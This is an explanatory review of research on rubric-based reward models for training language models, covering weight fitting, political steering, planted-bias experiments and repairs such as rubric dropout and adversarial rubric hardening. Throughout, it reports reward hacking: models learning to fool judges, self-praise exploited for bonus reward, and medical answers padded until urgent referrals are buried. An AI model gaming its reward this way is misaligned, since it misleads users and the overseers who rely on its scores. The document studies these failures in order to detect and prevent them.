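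The evidence is mixed. In one large set of experiments, changing the weight on one part of the reward mostly had the effect that the part's name suggested. In several others, language models trained on readable rubrics scored higher and higher while their answers got worse. The researchers trained their models in different ways, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### From a constitution to 89 weights

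Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *From Constitutions to Control*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution, a long document about how its Claude models should behave, into 329 rubric items. Each item has a definition, a scale and notes for the grader.

The researchers wanted every item to measure a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. For example, they replaced an item for political balance with two items, one for how fully an answer argues the left-wing case and one for how fully it argues the right-wing case. Together, the two scores distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

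Some behaviours are impossible to judge from one answer. If a model praises a user's poem, it might be sycophantic, telling the user what they want to hear, or the poem might be good. The grader therefore removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model, and scores how much its assessment changes.

Many of the 329 items rarely varied in the planned experiments, so Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 that varied enough or that they wanted to adjust. They used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, which anyone can download. Each model scored a set of answers on the remaining items, then read the whole constitution and ranked the same answers.

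The researchers fitted the weights to these rankings with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which an answer's chance of coming first is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or about 67 per cent. The same rule then determines the chance of each remaining answer coming next. The fitting gave each model its own reward, a weighted sum of 89 scores.

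### Changing one weight at a time

To shift a model's politics, Gaebler and colleagues changed the reward from r₀ to

r′ = r₀ + (β/2)·σ·(g_right − g_left),

where g_right and g_left are the scores for right-wing and left-wing argument, and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward. With β = 1, one extra point for right-wing argument raises the reward by half a standard deviation. For each of 1,000 political questions, they picked the answer with the highest reward from a prepared set and trained the model to imitate it.

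All three models became more conservative as β rose, even on seven topics left out of the training questions, including abortion, guns and climate. A separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, rated the political lean of the answers. The researchers could make Gemma and Qwen at least as liberal as the most liberal existing model they tested, and at least as conservative as the most conservative one.

They then raised the weights on four helpfulness items and left the harm weights unchanged. The models became more helpful but also more harmful, so it would have been wrong to assume that the change affected only helpfulness. However, the side effect was foreseeable, because the researchers had deliberately chosen requests where the more helpful of two known answers was also less safe.

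The political and helpfulness weights interfered with each other only a little. Changing a model's politics hardly affected how harmful it was. More weight on helpfulness made some models more liberal, most clearly Gemma when the researchers pushed it hard in the conservative direction. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable across the settings, although some models scored lower than they had before this training.

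This is good evidence that a weight can keep its meaning, but it covers only a few of the 89 items, with one training run for each setting.

### A weight that nobody wanted

The fitted reward for Gemma had a positive weight on sycophancy, even though the constitution Gemma had consulted discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. As with the vaccination weight in the flu example, the sign alone doesn't prove that Gemma likes flattery. But an answer with a higher sycophancy score would have earned more if its other scores were the same, so the weight was worth correcting. The researchers found the problem by reading the weights, without training anything.

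To test the correction, they told a model that the user liked or disliked a text and asked it to rate the text out of five. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would give the same rating either way. Penalising sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including on a type of text not used in training. Some gap remained, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

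Another experiment tested whether a rubric could block a bias in the data. For each person, a model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. Gaebler and colleagues altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Conventional neural reward models learned the bias, and so did the models trained with them. With the rubric-based rewards, the share of stereotypical recommendations barely changed.

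This is because the rubric has an item for how differently a model treats men and women, but none for who benefits, so no weight on that item can favour stereotypes over their opposites. Other items could still favour stereotypes if they happened to correlate with stereotypical answers. The comparison may also make the rubric look slightly better than it is, because its training data included unaltered rankings from the other experiments and only half as many of the altered labels as the neural models used.

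### Choosing from a fixed pool

In all these experiments, the reward only had to choose among answers that already existed. For a harmful request, the pool contained two answers from an existing dataset, a toned-down version and a refusal. An invented example shows why this makes the effect of a weight easy to predict. Suppose the weight on harm is −1 and the designer can vary the weight on helpfulness:

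| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Reward at weight 0.4 | Reward at weight 0.6 | Reward at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague help | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Full help | 3 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |

The best answer changes from refusal to vague help to full help as the weight rises, and a person can work this out on paper. Suppose a fourth answer fooled the judge into giving it 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harm. It would get the highest reward at any positive weight, but the model will never learn to produce it if it isn't in the pool.

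Reinforcement learning removes this protection, because the model writes the answers itself. If it even occasionally writes an answer that fools the judge, training can make such answers common. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether their reward would remain reliable under this kind of training.

Rubrics can fail under reinforcement learning in at least three ways: the judge can misapply a criterion, a necessary criterion can be missing, or the criteria can combine badly. Reading the rubric helps much more with some of these failures than with others.

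### When the judge gets a criterion wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with a more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts without influencing training.

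Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three checking models rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

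With the weaker judge, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve by the end of training. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in medicine. The better judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Both judges made similar kinds of mistake in similar proportions throughout training, so someone who had studied a judge's mistakes beforehand could have guessed which kinds would increase. Both runs used the same rubrics, so reading the rubrics would not have been enough to predict how the runs would differ.

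A judge can also have a general bias that affects every item it scores. Suppose that boasting makes it 5 percentage points more likely to pass any criterion, whatever the criterion is about. The expected reward then rises by

Σ_j w_j × 0.05 / Σ_j w_j = 0.05.

The weights cancel, so reweighting the rubric cannot remove the incentive to boast. With ten equally weighted criteria, boasting earns half as much reward as properly satisfying one criterion, and it may be much easier.

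Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases like this on purpose. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a particular habit, such as praising themselves. The bonus was not in the rubric. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus:

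| Task | Habit that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Using specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Using a set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Following instructions | Phrases of blessing | Did not begin | – |
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
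| Health questions | Using specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health questions | Using a set format | Did not begin | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in good answers. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, perhaps because training was already reinforcing the habit along with the good answers it appeared in. This evidence comes from only six runs of one small model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two remaining habits were too rare for the model to discover in time.

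Some bonuses did more damage than others. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, training without any bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, while the scores with bonuses for specific words and for blessings were 44.4 and 43.2, respectively.

### When a criterion is missing

An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with the better judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from before and after training. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

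| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

One sentence is enough to satisfy a criterion that an answer mention dehydration. Twenty such sentences can satisfy twenty criteria while making the advice the patient needs hard to find. Each added sentence also makes a false statement more likely, and the rubric may not penalise it.

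Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6 per cent rewarded them for being correct or leaving things out. Anyone can do that count before training, and it suggests that answers will get longer. During training, the share of criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent in the second. The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline.

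Spotting a particular missing criterion takes more thought, because the reader has to come up with it themselves. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics written by language models with rubrics written by human experts. The models' rubrics included only 26 to 54 per cent of the experts' criteria, depending on the method. In one example, a user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The experts' rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't asked for, and it led the judge to reject the honest answer.

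When the judge DeepSeek-v3.2 used the experts' rubrics instead of its own, it picked the better of two answers 84.9 per cent of the time, up from 57.8 per cent. The experts wrote their criteria without seeing any answers, so people can supply in advance much of what is missing. Some of the remaining errors came from judges that picked an answer even after finding that it failed an essential requirement.

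### When the criteria combine badly

A rubric can contain all the right criteria and still reward bad answers, because minor items can outweigh an essential one in a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which doctors wrote to check whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

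Shortening the answers by 42 per cent didn't reduce the loss. The loss fell by about a third when the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were put into groups and an answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on what the rubrics left out. The grouping result shows that the way the points combine also matters, though most of the loss remained.

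An example with two equally weighted criteria, a clear referral and a reminder to drink fluids, shows why grouping works. Suppose a model gives the referral 20 per cent of the time and the reminder 50 per cent of the time, independently of each other. If it learns to include the reminder every time, its expected reward rises by 0.25 under a weighted sum. If the two criteria form one group, the chance of satisfying both rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, so the expected reward rises by 0.1. From there, improving the referral by 50 percentage points adds 0.25 under the sum but 0.5 under grouping, so grouping gives the model more to gain from the referral. But grouping also makes the weights harder to interpret, because a criterion's effect on the expected reward depends on how often the model satisfies the rest of its group.

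The researchers also found the bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed, in percentage points:

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

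Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, name one extra item and score higher than before. This prediction from the reward came true. However, the researchers chose edits that resembled what trained models do, so they already had an idea of what to look for. They also had to run the judge on the edited answers, not just read the rubric.

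Their full method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The problem isn't universal, since judges without a rubric preferred the models trained on ordinary weighted sums for creative writing and general conversation.

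A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on the other criteria in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on criteria one at a time with its verdicts on the whole list at once. Qwen3-32B reached the same verdict on 88.7 per cent of individual criteria from HealthBench, but all the verdicts matched for only 36 per cent of the answers. Repeating the same evaluation gave the same verdicts at least 98 per cent of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the differences. Changing the order of the list could also flip a verdict. A reader can't see these effects in the rubric, because each criterion is worded the same whichever others surround it.

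If a rubric has no weights, a reader may be unable to tell which answer should win. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that when the rubric doesn't settle a conflict, for example between safety and brevity, the judge has to. The judge may agree with people about the winner even though nothing in the rubric supports the choice. A careful reader can at least notice from the rubric that two criteria conflict and that no rule ranks them.

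### Dropping criteria at random

A model can learn a shortcut because the same criteria reward that shortcut at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a random selection of criteria at each step. Within a step, they score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair. They always use the full rubric for evaluation.

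They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers to separate test questions. These are the stronger model's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Model size | Medicine, all criteria | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
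| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The largest model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used every criterion, and 16.4 points with dropout. In medicine, dropping 60 per cent of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none. A method that put more weight on whichever criteria best separated the current answers also did worse than the unchanged rubric.

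Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure almost the same thing and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

Dropout makes any single reward harder to interpret. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and an answer satisfies six. Its reward is 0.6 under the full rubric, but with five criteria dropped it could range from 0.2 to 1. To check one reward, a person would need to know which criteria counted at that step. The average over all possible selections is still 0.6, so the full rubric still accurately describes what training favours on average.

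In these experiments, the rubric was also a better guide to behaviour when training used dropout. In science, for the largest model, the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge rejected on 29.5 per cent of criteria with dropout and 37.3 per cent without it. The finished models met the criteria more often, even though the reward at each step was less predictable. A reader who had only the rubric couldn't have foreseen this, because the rubric is identical in both cases. They would also need to know how the training works, as with Q-learning and Sarsa in the cliff example.

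### Attacking the rubric before training

Another repair is to look for the shortcuts in advance. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion in the rubric. If a second model confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one of their examples, the rubric only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

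Rubrics from this method, called RubricArmor, picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best existing method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so they remained just as easy to read. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacking model described possible flaws instead of writing out actual bad answers.

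The researchers then used the rubrics for reinforcement learning with three models. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style. This is encouraging because padding is a common way to exploit a rubric, but the evidence is indirect, since the researchers didn't track whether the models' rewards and the real quality of their answers diverged during training.

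This method systematically applies a check that a careful reader of a rubric might make, which is to imagine a bad answer and see whether it would score well. It works best against missing and vague criteria. It is less reliable when the models that confirm the flaws make mistakes, because those mistakes can end up in the rubric. A model in training will also produce far more answers than seven rounds of attacks can cover.

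Developers can catch some of the remaining failures by watching the training run. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs without being told which bias they had planted. In five of the six runs with hacking, its estimate of when the hacking began was within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that developers can measure without an outside judge. They asked the model to write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models rated the answers highest, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.
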